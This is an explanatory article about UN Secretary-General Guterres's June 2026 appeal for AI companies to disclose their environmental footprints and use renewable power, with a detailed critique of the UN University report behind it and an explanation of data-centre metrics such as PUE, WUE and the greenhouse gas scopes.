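# Guterres's June 2026 call for AI companies to disclose their environmental costs and use renewable power

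## What Guterres asked of AI companies, and on what occasion

On 23 June 2026, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at London Climate Action Week, an annual series of climate conferences and events. He asked every major artificial intelligence (AI) company to "measure and publicly disclose the full environmental impact of its systems", covering their carbon, water and land footprints, and to promise that by 2030 renewable energy would power "every data centre" it uses. He called the two requests the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. Both appear in a single sentence of the official text, *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week* (2026), in a passage on AI of about fifteen short lines.

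A footprint here means the greenhouse gas that an activity emits, the water it consumes or the land it occupies, whether directly or indirectly, for instance at a power station. Compliance with the appeal was voluntary, because a Secretary-General can publish reports, convene meetings and put pressure on governments and firms, but cannot make rules for companies.

### Data centres, training and inference, and units of electricity

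A data centre is a building that houses servers (computers that do work for users somewhere else) and the equipment that cools and powers them. AI is only one of the things that run there. Al-Monitor's *UN chief urges AI firms to come clean over environmental footprint* (2026) refers to "vast server warehouses powering AI and other digital services", and those other services include e-mail, video streaming and bank payments. Guterres said that "AI data centres" already consume more electricity than most nations, but the totals that support this comparison cover all data centres, whatever work they do.

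AI companies use these buildings for training and inference. In training, servers process huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust a model's internal numbers, over weeks or months, until its output is good enough. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. One answer uses very little electricity compared with a training run, but people ask for billions of them. *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release from the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), gives estimates from a report by UN University, the UN's research and teaching arm. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours, and training GPT-4 took between 50 and 70. Answering ChatGPT prompts takes roughly 383 gigawatt-hours a year. Inference accounts for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy use, so a company that reported only on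 training would leave out most of what Guterres was asking about.

A kilowatt-hour is the electricity a 1,000-watt heater uses in one hour. A gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours, and a terawatt-hour is a billion. According to UNRIC, the world's data centres used about 448 terawatt-hours in 2025, which would rank them eleventh among countries by electricity use, behind France and ahead of Saudi Arabia.

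### A speech about two crises

Guterres gave the address at the Guildhall, a fifteenth-century hall in the City of London, to an audience that included ambassadors, ministers and the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan. The address was mainly about the climate and energy crises, not AI. The full title of the United Nations' *Special Address by the Secretary-General on the Global Response* (2026) includes "the Climate and Energy Crises", and Guterres called his theme "a Tale of Two Crises".

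Guterres spoke about climate during a heatwave across Europe. In the United Nations' automatic transcript of the event, which is not an official record, the host, the Bloomberg journalist Mishal Husain, tells the audience that Britain expects to break its June temperature record. Guterres told them it was the hottest day of the year so far. He also spoke about energy, at a time when war involving Iran, Israel and the United States had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, as Johnson explains in *Climate crisis*, an account for the UN's news service. Guterres called the result "the mother of all energy shocks". He cited the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, as saying that the shock rivalled the oil upheavals of the 1970s and the turmoil after Russia's invasion of Ukraine combined.

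He argued that fossil fuels cause both crises and that a fast move to clean energy would address both. He set out seven steps. The first was for governments to cut emissions fast enough to limit how far, and for how long, warming exceeds 1.5 degrees Celsius. The second was for them to respond to the energy shock without new coal, oil and gas projects, tax the windfall profits of fossil fuel companies and expand electricity grids. The third concerned AI data centres, one of the fastest-growing sources of energy demand. The other four were a fair deal for workers and for countries that produce fossil fuels or minerals, protection against the climate damage already under way, cheaper finance for developing countries, and the defence of science against disinformation.

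Guterres raised AI as a problem of electricity demand, but he first said that it can speed up climate solutions, help cure disease and transform education, and that "we must harness that potential". By 2030, he said, only five countries might use more power than data centres do, and the water that data centres consume in a year could cover the basic needs of sub-Saharan Africa's 1.3 billion people. He added that data centres occupy land, often in places that see few of the benefits, and that the people who live near them are "often left in the dark" about what they consume.

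His second step bears directly on the AI request, though he did not link the two. He complained that clean energy projects sometimes wait years for a grid connection, and he asked governments for faster permits, more transmission lines and more storage. A company that accepts the 2030 commitment can sign contracts and pay for new wind and solar farms, but it cannot build the national grid, so its success would depend in part on governments doing what he had asked of them a few minutes earlier.

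### Proposed or launched

Accounts differ on whether Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative or proposed it. Reuters' *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026) and Al-Monitor report that he launched it, as does UN University's press release, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). St. John (2026), in *‘It is time to come clean’*, wrote for the Associated Press that he "proposed" it, and Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI’s Environmental Impact* (2026) refers to a plan to create it.

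The cautious reporters were right. "I am proposing" appears in both the official text and the automatic transcript, so no editor softened the verb afterwards. Guterres could have used a stronger verb, as he had under his first step, when he said "I am launching a global Call to Action on Methane". Methane is a gas that warms the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide but breaks down within a decade or two.

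Guterres's methane call was more detailed than his request to AI companies. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *London Climate Action Week* (2026) lists its nine priority actions across fossil fuels, agriculture and waste. Guterres also asked governments to set a global standard of near-zero methane emissions along the oil and gas industry's whole supply chain. He said "voluntary action is no longer enough" because only 12 per cent of the more than 5,000 methane leak warnings sent by the UN's alert system had drawn a response.

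He asked AI companies only for voluntary action. He named no reporting standard, date for a first disclosure, auditor, body to collect the figures or penalty, and the 2030 date applies only to the renewable energy commitment. He promised to convene leaders in September on the energy transition but announced no meeting on AI. Johnson wrote in a summary for UN News that the plan would "require" the companies to disclose, which is stronger than anything Guterres said. Guterres did not explain why he treated the two industries so differently. One likely reason is that satellites can detect a methane leak whether or not the operator admits to it, but they can't measure a data centre's water use, so a regulator who wants to set limits needs the companies' figures first.

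He also did not define "major AI company", and the term is ambiguous. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent much or all of their computing from data-centre owners such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. If a developer trains a model in a rented data centre, the developer, the owner or both could report the water used, or each could leave it to the other.

### The list without electricity

Guterres's list of things for AI companies to disclose includes carbon, water and land but not electricity, although press summaries often add it. PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026) lists "energy, water, and land", and Axios' *UN's renewable-powered AI goal meets physical reality* (2026) lists the same three. Both leave out carbon.

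The difference is not pedantic. To estimate the footprint of a data centre's electricity, an analyst multiplies two numbers:

footprint = electricity used × footprint intensity

The intensity is the footprint of one kilowatt-hour, and it depends on how the electricity was made. Suppose that two companies each report a million tonnes of carbon dioxide from their electricity. One may have used 2 terawatt-hours from a grid that emits 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the other 10 terawatt-hours from a grid that emits 100 grams. The second company used five times as much electricity, but a reader who has only the emissions total cannot see this or check the calculation. A company could therefore do what Guterres literally asked without disclosing its electricity use, which is the number grid planners most want.

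He probably did not intend the gap. In the conversation after the speech, included in the United Nations transcript, he said that the owners of these companies owe it to the community to state how much energy, water and land they consume, but he did not mention carbon. His two statements together ask for all four quantities, but the official text asks for three, and UN offices have repeated that version.

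It is also unclear how finely a company should break its figures down. Guterres asked for the impact of each company's "systems", but his complaint was about communities that know nothing of the infrastructure going up around them. A single company-wide total would not help a town in a drought, which needs to know how much water the data centre outside it draws from the local supply. In the conversation with Husain, he said that local authorities have a vital interest in the effect on their own areas and that consumers have a right to know the real cost of what they use. Consumers would need something like a figure per request. UN University adds another purpose, comparison across companies, which would require them all to count in the same way. The sentence in the speech is loose enough to cover all of these, so a company could satisfy it with the least useful kind of figure.

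### Renewable, not carbon-free

The second request also has a wording problem. Renewable energy means sources such as wind, solar and hydropower. Several technology companies prefer the wider category of carbon-free energy, which includes nuclear power; St. John names Amazon and Google among those with plans that rely on both solar and nuclear. Axios pointed out that Guterres's choice of "renewable" leaves nuclear power out. His spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, told the outlet that the initiative was not meant to prescribe or exclude governments' energy choices. But the request was addressed to companies, and Dujarric's answer does not settle whether a data centre that runs on nuclear power would meet it.

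Guterres was less strict when he spoke without a script. In the United Nations transcript, he tells Husain that it would be normal for these companies to invest, or to "make the contracts necessary", so that "clean sources of energy" cover all their consumption. "Clean" could include nuclear. The mention of contracts is at least as important, because powering every data centre with renewable energy might mean that wind and solar farms supply each building around the clock, or that a company buys as much renewable electricity over a year as it uses, wherever and whenever it is generated. These differ greatly in cost and difficulty. The speech seems to call for physical supply, but his remark about contracts suggests that purchases would be enough.

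Husain also asked Guterres how much of a response he had received from the industry so far. "We will see", he answered. He thought the request was perfectly reasonable and even good for the companies, because without published figures some people will claim that AI consumes much more than it does.

### What was new in June 2026

Guterres had made the renewable energy request eleven months earlier, in a climate address in New York on 22 July 2025. In the United Nations' *A Moment of Opportunity* (2025), he calls on "every major tech firm" to power all its data centres with "100% renewables by 2030", and asks the technology sector and other industries to use water sustainably in cooling systems. He said then that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes, and that the largest would soon use twenty times that. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he had said that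 AI must run on sustainable energy, according to the remarks published by the United Nations, but he set no date or percentage. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that data centres and their supply chains must switch to clean power and not shift costs to vulnerable communities, according to the United Nations record.

In London he addressed AI companies rather than technology firms in general, and he dropped "100%", though "every data centre" means much the same. He kept the same deadline, so companies had almost a year less to meet it. The main addition was the call for disclosure. In New York he had asked firms to use water sustainably but not to report how much they used, and he had not mentioned the land that data centres take up.

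That addition can be traced to *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a report published by UN University's Institute for Water, Environment and Health, in Canada, on 3 June 2026, twenty days before the speech. Its recommendations, as UNRIC summarises them, include disclosure standards that cover carbon, water and land together, in standardised units, for both training and inference. UN University wrote on the day of the speech that these recommendations had inspired the announcement. Guterres asked for disclosure of the same three footprints, and his comparison with the water needs of sub-Saharan Africa comes from the report. He left out the standardised units and the explicit mention of training and inference. The report also recommends that governments require such reporting, whereas Guterres appealed to the companies' goodwill.

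Since the previous summer, Guterres had been calling for AI companies to use renewable power. The report's lead author, Miriam Aczel, is wary of treating renewables as sufficient. She said in the June release that if we judge AI by carbon alone, "we might think that renewables make AI infrastructure clean", but that switching to them can solve one problem and create others for water and land.

Some coverage does not clearly separate the two events. The Next Web's *UN urges AI firms to come clean on their environmental costs*, for example, covers the report's projections, its six principles and Guterres's appeal within a few paragraphs, so a reader could easily mistake the report and the initiative for one document. Guterres did not mention the UN University report in his speech. He announced a different report that day, by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, on climate tipping points.

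Guterres's second term as UN secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, four years before the proposal's deadline at the end of 2030. Any work to turn the proposal into a reporting scheme, or to hold companies to the deadline, will therefore fall mostly to his successor.

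## How the UN University report calculated the footprints

Aczel and colleagues took published estimates of how much electricity the world's data centres use and multiplied them by the global average carbon, water and land footprint of a kilowatt-hour. They did not measure any data centre for their report. They used the same method for a single AI-generated image, the training of GPT-4 and all the world's data centres. The arithmetic is simple, so it is fairly easy to check how reliable the figures Guterres cited in London are.

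### Electricity times a world average

Most grids draw on several kinds of power plant. To get the intensity of a whole grid, an analyst weights each source by its share of the supply:

grid intensity = sum of (share of each source × footprint of one kilowatt-hour from that source)

When the world's mix of sources is used, the sum is a global average. Aczel and colleagues cite six earlier studies for their averages, published between 2015 and 2023. Kaveh Madani, who directs the UN University institute and is one of the report's six authors, co-wrote all six studies. Specialists often build on their own work, and this is not improper. But the report does not compare these intensities with anyone else's, which matters a great deal for water.

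The table gives the main results of Aczel and colleagues. Carbon footprints are given in tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) equivalent, which counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.

| | All data centres, 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | AI alone, 2025 | AI alone, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | 448 | 945 | 93 | 378 |
| Carbon (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | 189 | 399 | 40 | 158 |
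| Water (trillion litres) | 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Land (square kilometres) | 6,900 | 14,500 | 1,400 | 5,700 |

Dividing the footprint totals by the electricity used recovers the averages per kilowatt-hour. For 2025, 189 million tonnes of carbon emissions divided by 448 terawatt-hours is 422 grams per kilowatt-hour. The same calculation gives about 10 litres of water and 154 square centimetres of land, roughly the size of a postcard. The 2025 water total looks slightly too high, though not by enough to affect any conclusion. The report's figures for 2030, for GPT-4 and for a single image all imply just under 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate 448 terawatt-hours would need 4.4 trillion litres.

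The land figure most naturally means that power plants, mines and reservoirs covering 6,900 square kilometres would have to operate all year to supply the data centres. Land is not used up as water is, so adding the land totals of successive years would count the same ground repeatedly. Carbon totals can be added, because a power station emits new carbon dioxide every year.

Dividing the report's 2030 carbon footprint of 399 million tonnes by its projected electricity use of 945 terawatt-hours again gives 422 grams per kilowatt-hour. In effect, the 2030 figure is based on the same emissions per kilowatt-hour as in 2025, although Guterres told his London audience that wind and solar had grown by more than world electricity demand the year before. If the average fell by a fifth, to 338 grams, the 2030 total would be about 319 million tonnes, so the report's figure is probably too high as a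 forecast.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects electricity to become cleaner. Its April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that emissions associated with data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That is less than UN University's total for 2030, even though data centres would be using more electricity by 2035. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the agency's main projection was that data centres would use 1,193 terawatt-hours in 2035. Dividing the projected emissions by that figure gives roughly 290 grams per kilowatt-hour. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different editions and the IEA may count fewer kinds of emission than UN University does. The water and land averages could rise or fall as the grid changes, since some low-carbon sources need more of both than coal does.

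The arithmetic behind Guterres's comparison with sub-Saharan Africa is also roughly right. Aczel and colleagues count 20 litres per person per day as the basic need. For 1.3 billion people over 365 days, that is 9.5 trillion litres, and the projected 9.3 trillion is about 2 per cent less. The comparison sounds enormous partly because 20 litres is a bare minimum, far less than people with piped water normally use. The report's comparisons with household electricity in the region also use a low benchmark, an assumed 130 kilowatt-hours per person per year, which a 1,000-watt heater would use in five and a half days.

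### All data centres, or AI alone

The arithmetic is sound, but Guterres used totals for all data centres to describe AI. UNRIC went further in the subheading of its release, writing that by 2030 "AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people". The UN's office in India also attributed the same total to AI in *AI’s environmental costs threaten water, land and climate*, calling it "AI-related water consumption".

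The report distinguishes AI's footprint from that of data centres as a whole. It puts AI's share of data-centre electricity at about 20 per cent in 2025 and, following "some projections", at 40 per cent in 2030. That would be 378 of 945 terawatt-hours, which would place AI fourteenth among countries by electricity use. AI's share of the water would meet the basic needs of a little over 500 million people. By the report's figures, the UN's publicity therefore overstated AI's water use by a factor of two and a half.

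Guterres was talking about total consumption, but the wording is partly defensible because AI accounts for most of the growth. Aczel and colleagues take their figure of 93 terawatt-hours for AI in 2025 from a market-research firm, Gartner (2025), which expected AI servers to account for 64 per cent of the increase in data-centre demand by 2030.

The 20 per cent figure is itself too low because it counts the electricity that AI servers use but not the electricity used to cool them. Gartner (2026), published a week after the UN University report, estimates that data centres used 447 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which AI-optimised servers used 95, conventional servers 193, and cooling and other infrastructure 159. AI servers therefore used a third of all server electricity. If they also accounted for a third of the electricity used by cooling and other infrastructure, AI's total would be about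 147 terawatt-hours, about 50 per cent more than the report's figure.

A third is probably too high. AI servers tend to sit in large, modern buildings, and the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7 per cent of consumption in an efficient data centre of this kind, against more than 30 per cent in some older company-run ones. The type of server also doesn't cleanly separate AI from other work, because scientists run simulations on the same kind of accelerated server and some AI work runs on ordinary ones. Between a fifth and a third is a fair estimate for 2025.

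The projected 40 per cent for 2030 already looks low. Gartner's 2025 release projected 44 per cent, or 432 terawatt-hours. In June 2026 the firm forecast that AI servers would use 31 per cent of the total in 2026, and its figures imply 37 per cent for 2027. If these forecasts are right, AI will reach the report's 2030 share about two years early, again not counting its cooling.

### Reservoirs and the water average

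UN University's totals work out to ten litres of water per kilowatt-hour, nearly eight times the rate implied by IEA figures. The engineering firm Arup quotes an IEA estimate that data centres consume 560 billion litres a year, rising to 1,200 billion by 2030. Dividing these amounts by the IEA's electricity figures, 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 945 in 2030, gives about 1.3 litres per kilowatt-hour.

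The IEA's water figure probably includes at least some of the water that power plants consume, as well as the water that data centres use for cooling. *Tech Thirst*, written by Le and Selvaraju for the consultancy Rystad Energy, puts direct cooling at 222 billion litres in 2025, well under half of the IEA's figure.

The most likely explanation for the gap is hydropower. A dam turns a stretch of river into a lake, which loses more water to evaporation than the river would have because its surface is larger. Analysts can calculate the dam's water footprint by dividing that loss by the electricity it generates. The footprint can be very large for a wide, shallow reservoir in a hot country. Coal and nuclear plants also evaporate water in their cooling systems, but much less per kilowatt-hour than such a reservoir does.

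The report's national figures suggest that its water footprints include evaporation from reservoirs. Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of Brazil's electricity, most of which comes from dams, at almost 29 litres per kilowatt-hour, 191 per cent above the world average. Canada, Switzerland and Sweden, which also have a lot of hydropower, are all at more than twice the average. Turbines return the water that passes through them to the river, so evaporation behind the dams seems the only likely explanation for these high figures. Bioenergy also raises the average. The report gives it a water footprint more than thirty times that of coal, since crops need water to grow.

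A minority of plants can greatly raise a grid's average water consumption. In a made-up example, dams supply 15 per cent of a grid's electricity and lose 55 litres per kilowatt-hour to evaporation, while all other plants consume 2 litres. The average is 0.15 × 55 + 0.85 × 2, or just under 10 litres, and the dams account for more than four-fifths of it. Without reservoir evaporation, the average would be 1.7 litres.

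There are reasons to count at least part of the water that evaporates from hydropower reservoirs. People and farms downstream lose that water, and rising demand for electricity gives governments a reason to build more dams. But many reservoirs also store irrigation water or hold back floods, so attributing all the evaporation to electricity overstates electricity's share. Attributing it to data centres is also difficult because evaporation depends mainly on the size of the lake and the weather. An existing reservoir loses about the same amount of water whether or not a new data centre connects to the grid, so the extra demand does not cause the loss in the way that it causes a gas plant to burn more gas.

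The comparison with the basic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa depends on choosing a high water intensity that the IEA does not use. Neither Guterres nor UNRIC told readers this. At the IEA's 1.2 trillion litres, data centres in 2030 would still consume enough water to meet the basic needs of about 164 million people, and AI alone enough for perhaps 65 million.

A third figure is close to the UN University total but may not measure the same thing. According to The Brussels Times' *Data centres' worldwide water use to hit 5 billion cubic metres*, the European Commission has warned that data centres could use about that much water, or 5 trillion litres, a year by 2027. "Use" can mean water withdrawn, which is everything a plant takes from a river, including what it puts back, or water consumed, which is only the part that evaporates or otherwise fails to return. Power plants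 withdraw far more than they consume, so if the Commission's figure counts withdrawals, the similarity is a coincidence.

Using the world average also introduces error because data centres are not distributed around the world as power plants are. According to the IEA, American data centres used 183 of the 416 terawatt-hours that data centres consumed worldwide in 2024. Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of American electricity at least 43 per cent below the world average, so using the average overstates the water footprint of American data centres by nearly 0.8 trillion litres, out of a world total of about 4.1 trillion that year. The error in the carbon figure is smaller because the American grid is 18 per cent cleaner than average, while the Chinese grid, which serves the second-largest group of data centres, is 21 per cent dirtier. The researchers had national intensities for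 the twenty biggest hubs, and the IEA had published electricity use for the largest regions, so the researchers could have at least partly weighted the average by where data centres use electricity.

### What the totals leave out

Reservoirs and the world average push the water total up, but the report also keeps its totals down by counting only the footprints of generating electricity. It mentions the direct cooling of data centres, the mining of minerals for chips and batteries, and the disposal of old hardware, but includes none of these in the totals. Some coverage obscures this. Zawya reported that data centres "consumed 4.5 trillion litres of water", but the report's figure covers only water lost at power stations, reservoirs and farms, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away.

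Including the missing cooling water would barely change the world total. Le and Selvaraju's 222 billion litres for 2025 would add about 5 per cent to UN University's figure. For 2030 they expect as much as 644 billion litres, which would add 7 per cent, or 388 billion if operators work hard to save water. They estimate that generating an American data centre's electricity can use more than twice as much water as the centre uses on site. In UN University's world figures, it uses about twenty times as much, which is another sign of how much the treatment of reservoirs matters.

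For people who live near a data centre, however, on-site cooling is often the main issue, and the report's total of 4.5 trillion litres leaves it out. Several of the report's examples, including its most vivid ones, concern this kind of water use. Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres in 2021, a year of severe drought, after earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million, and local farmers objected. Even if the total included on-site cooling, 84 million litres would be too small to notice in it. A figure calculated by this method would therefore do little for the communities that Guterres wanted to see better informed.

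Leaving out hardware also makes the carbon total too low. Making chips and servers emits greenhouse gases, as does producing steel and concrete for the buildings that house them. The UN University report does not estimate these emissions. It gives a separate figure of up to 2.5 million tonnes of discarded AI equipment a year by 2030, but does not convert this waste into carbon, water or land footprints.

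### Where 945 terawatt-hours comes from

All the 2030 totals depend on one IEA electricity projection of 945 terawatt-hours, taken from the Base Case, the central scenario of the agency's 2025 work. The modellers started with industry forecasts of server shipments and estimated how much data-centre capacity the servers would need. In the Base Case, the world has 226 gigawatts of capacity in 2030 and uses 48 per cent of it on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about 950 terawatt-hours, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

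The IEA's other scenarios for 2030 range from 669 terawatt-hours, if AI adoption disappoints and bottlenecks slow construction, to 1,264, if adoption is faster and supply chains hold up. With UN University's intensities, this range would mean 282 to 533 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 6.6 to 12.5 trillion litres of water. Aczel and colleagues give only one total for each footprint and write that consumption "could exceed" 945 terawatt-hours, which makes a figure from the middle of the IEA's wide range sound like a minimum.

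The report's starting figure of 448 terawatt-hours for 2025 appears to come from Gartner, whose 2025 release gives exactly that number. The IEA now puts that year at 485. Combining Gartner's figure with the IEA's projection of 945 slightly exaggerates the growth, giving a rise of 111 per cent compared with 96 per cent in the IEA's own figures. The report's phrase "roughly double" is accurate either way.

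The UN University report cites the 2025 edition of the IEA's projections, although the agency published an update in April 2026, about two months before the report came out. The update raised the projection for 2030 only slightly, from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours. Within that total, the IEA expects consumption in AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. It judged the most aggressive scenarios for this decade less likely than before, because of shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment, but saw a chance of faster growth after 2030. Gartner raised its forecast for 2030 from 980 terawatt-hours in November 2025 to over 1,200 by June 2026. The report's electricity figure is still in line with the IEA's, but it is more than a fifth too low if Gartner's latest forecast is right.

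The two institutions disagree about efficiency. The IEA's Base Case already assumes that data centres will waste less electricity on cooling and other overheads. Its High Efficiency Case, which assumes better hardware and software, meets the same demand for digital services with 792 terawatt-hours in 2030, 16 per cent less than the Base Case. Aczel and colleagues doubt that such savings would last. They argue that cheaper AI will lead people to use more of it, which could cancel the saving. This is called the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that England burnt more coal after learning to use it more efficiently.

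According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. This fits the rebound argument but does not prove it, because AI could have spread for other reasons, such as better models. The report does not estimate the size of the rebound.

### A small share of the world's electricity

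Data centres look bigger when compared with countries than when measured as a share of world electricity use, because most countries use so little that even a small share of the world total ranks high. The IEA estimates that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and will use just under 3 per cent in 2030. It expects them to account for less than a tenth of the growth in world demand over that period, behind industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning, and concludes that their share "remains limited". UN University uses nearly the same percentages but leads with the country rankings, which are also correct.

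A global share of 3 per cent can also hide heavy demand on local grids. The IEA warns that data centres can be harder to integrate than electric vehicles because they are more geographically concentrated. In Ireland, they used 21 per cent of metered electricity in 2023, up from 5 per cent in 2015, and the grid operator paused new connections around Dublin until 2028. The global share is a better guide to climate impact, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

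### How the report was received

Journalists mostly repeated the report's totals. Envirotec, a trade magazine, noted that the authors describe their work as the most comprehensive assessment yet, and Zawya listed the figures for electricity, water and carbon without discussing the method. No detailed critique of the calculation seems to have appeared. The IEA's figures come closest to a published challenge, but the agency did not produce them in response to the report.

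Aczel and colleagues disagree with the IEA on web search as well as on water. They calculate that adding AI to all of the world's roughly 5 trillion annual searches would take 15 terawatt-hours a year if each used 3 watt-hours. The IEA calculates that moving all conventional searches to simple AI text queries would take less than 4 terawatt-hours. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that many AI queries use far less than 3 watt-hours, so their figure is better understood as a high scenario than as an estimate.

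In the 3 June release, Madani said that the report "is not a case against artificial intelligence" but a call to use it responsibly. His statement addresses a likely objection about the report's motive, but the harder questions about reservoirs and the use of a world average remain open.

### What the authors want companies to disclose

Some of these weaknesses come from a lack of data. The report had to multiply a global estimate by a global average partly because few AI developers publish enough data for a finer calculation. It proposes better disclosure as the remedy. Transparency is the first of its six principles, and the report asks for "standardized, comparable disclosure of energy use", along with the resulting water, land and carbon footprints. Guterres's list does not include energy use.

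The report's proposal is also more detailed. Aczel and colleagues want developers and service providers to publish separate accounts for training, deployment and particular tasks, to show which kinds of work cause most of the impact. They want international standards bodies to agree on how to measure, since otherwise each company can choose the method that makes its footprint look smallest. Because of the reservoir problem, two companies with identical data centres could both follow respectable methods and report water footprints that differ several-fold.

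The report recommends that companies publish each footprint twice, once using the average mix of the local grid, known as a location-based estimate, and once using the global average. The local figure reflects the choice of site, while the global figure removes that effect and is proportional to electricity use. Signing a contract for renewable power would change neither figure, because both are based on average grid supply rather than the power a company has bought. A company could therefore meet the 2030 renewable power commitment through contracts, as Guterres's remarks to Husain seemed to allow, without directly improving either figure.

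The recommendations that UNRIC lists cover siting, planning, efficiency, disclosure and how people use AI, but do not include Guterres's request for renewable power. The release also calls for limits on the length of AI answers and the resolution of generated images, which Guterres did not mention in London. The UN University report estimated the footprints of electricity, whereas Guterres asked each company to disclose "the full environmental impact" of its systems, which would have to include the cooling water and the hardware.

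## How a company measures the footprint of its data centres

UN University used world averages because it had no meter readings. A company that runs its own data centres has meter readings and calculates its published figures from them mostly by multiplication. Companies can still disagree about what to multiply by and how much of the result to attribute to AI.

Take a data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment draw 100 megawatts on average, day and night, all year.

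### Electricity

The operator needs meters in at least two places. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024), which contain the measuring rules for data centres in the European Union, put one where power enters the site. The other goes at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that keeps the computing equipment running through short outages. The meter at the entrance gives the total energy, to which the operator adds any fuel it uses for cooling. The meter at the battery system gives the energy for computing. Dividing one by the other gives power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

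PUE = total energy ÷ computing energy

A PUE of 1 would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses used no electricity. At a PUE of 1.2, the example data centre draws 120 megawatts. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it uses 1,051 gigawatt-hours, of which 876 go to computing. A draft labelling scheme from the European Commission (2026) would give the data centre a B on a scale from A to G.

PUE measures only overhead, so an idle server's electricity still counts as computing energy. If the operator installed more efficient servers that cut computing power from 100 megawatts to 80, and overhead stayed at 20, PUE would worsen from 1.2 to 1.25 even though total electricity use fell by a sixth. PUE also depends on where the company meters computing energy. Some power is lost between the battery system and the servers, and the EU's usual method counts that loss as computing energy. A company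 that meters at the servers will report a slightly higher PUE for the same building.

### Water

Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, is the number of litres of water a data centre consumes for each kilowatt-hour of computing energy. At a WUE of 0.3, the example data centre's direct water use, meaning the water it consumes on site, is about 263 million litres a year, mostly for cooling.

The international standard for WUE, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2022), measures water consumption, which is the water that enters the site minus the water that leaves it. The European Commission uses the same name for a different ratio, which divides all the water that enters by the computing energy. If the example data centre takes in 400 million litres and sends 137 million back through the sewer, its WUE is 0.3 by the international formula and 0.46 by the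 European one. The Commission's rules also label the total intake "total water consumption", so a reader could easily compare one site's intake with another's consumption. Neither ratio shows whether the water came from a drinking supply, though the Commission collects that figure separately.

Indirect water use happens mainly at power stations and reservoirs, where the company has no meter, so it has to estimate the amount from its total electricity use. UN University's world average puts the example site's indirect use at about 10.4 billion litres, roughly forty times what the site consumes directly. Other researchers use much lower rates. *Position* (2026), a paper on open-source models, assumes 1.8 to 4.0 litres per kilowatt-hour for direct and indirect consumption together, which would put the site's total between 1.9 and 4.2 billion litres.

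Even the direct water figure can be miscalculated. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy behind language models, adds the on-site and off-site water rates and multiplies the sum by the data centre's total energy. But the international WUE applies only to computing energy. Multiplying that WUE by total energy gives 315 million litres on site instead of 263 million.

### Carbon

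Most companies count their greenhouse gas emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which divides them into three scopes. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* defines Scope 1 as emissions from sources that the company owns or controls. In a data centre, these are mainly backup generators, any on-site gas turbines and refrigerant leaks from the cooling system. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the company's value chain, from the manufacture of its servers to the use of its products.

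For each source of emissions, the company multiplies a measure of activity, such as litres of diesel or kilowatt-hours of electricity, by an emission factor. At the world average of 422 grams per kilowatt-hour, the example's electricity use accounts for about 444,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The Protocol recommends more specific factors where they exist. On the average American grid, the same electricity use would account for about 364,000 tonnes. In Switzerland, where Aczel and colleagues put the emission factor at 37 grams, it would account for 39,000. A company can also calculate its Scope 2 emissions from its electricity contracts, which may give a far lower figure than using the local grid's emission factor.

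Emissions from an on-site gas turbine are Scope 1 if the data centre's operator owns the turbine, and usually Scope 2 if another firm owns it and sells the power to the operator. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on corporate accounting, calls the Scope 2 treatment of on-site power plants unsettled and finds no established way to pass their emissions on to the customers who use the computing.

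### Land

Guterres asked for a land footprint but did not say which land to count. UN University counts land used for energy infrastructure, reservoirs and fuel extraction, but not the data centre itself. Its method gives about 16 square kilometres for the example. The European Commission asks operators for the data centre's total floor area across all storeys. ISO/IEC define land consumption as soil's loss of permeability to water, which would include car parks and access roads as well as buildings.

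If the example data centre were a three-storey building on two hectares of ground, its owner could therefore justify reporting its land footprint as two hectares, six hectares or about 1,600 hectares. There is less agreement about what to measure for land than for the other two footprints.

### AI's share of a building

A company that wants to report AI's footprint separately has to split each building's electricity between AI and other work. Suppose AI servers make up a quarter of the machines in the example and use 40 per cent of the computing energy. If the company splits the building's total by computing energy, AI's share is 420 gigawatt-hours. If it splits the total by server-hours and all the machines run all year, AI's share is 263 gigawatt-hours.

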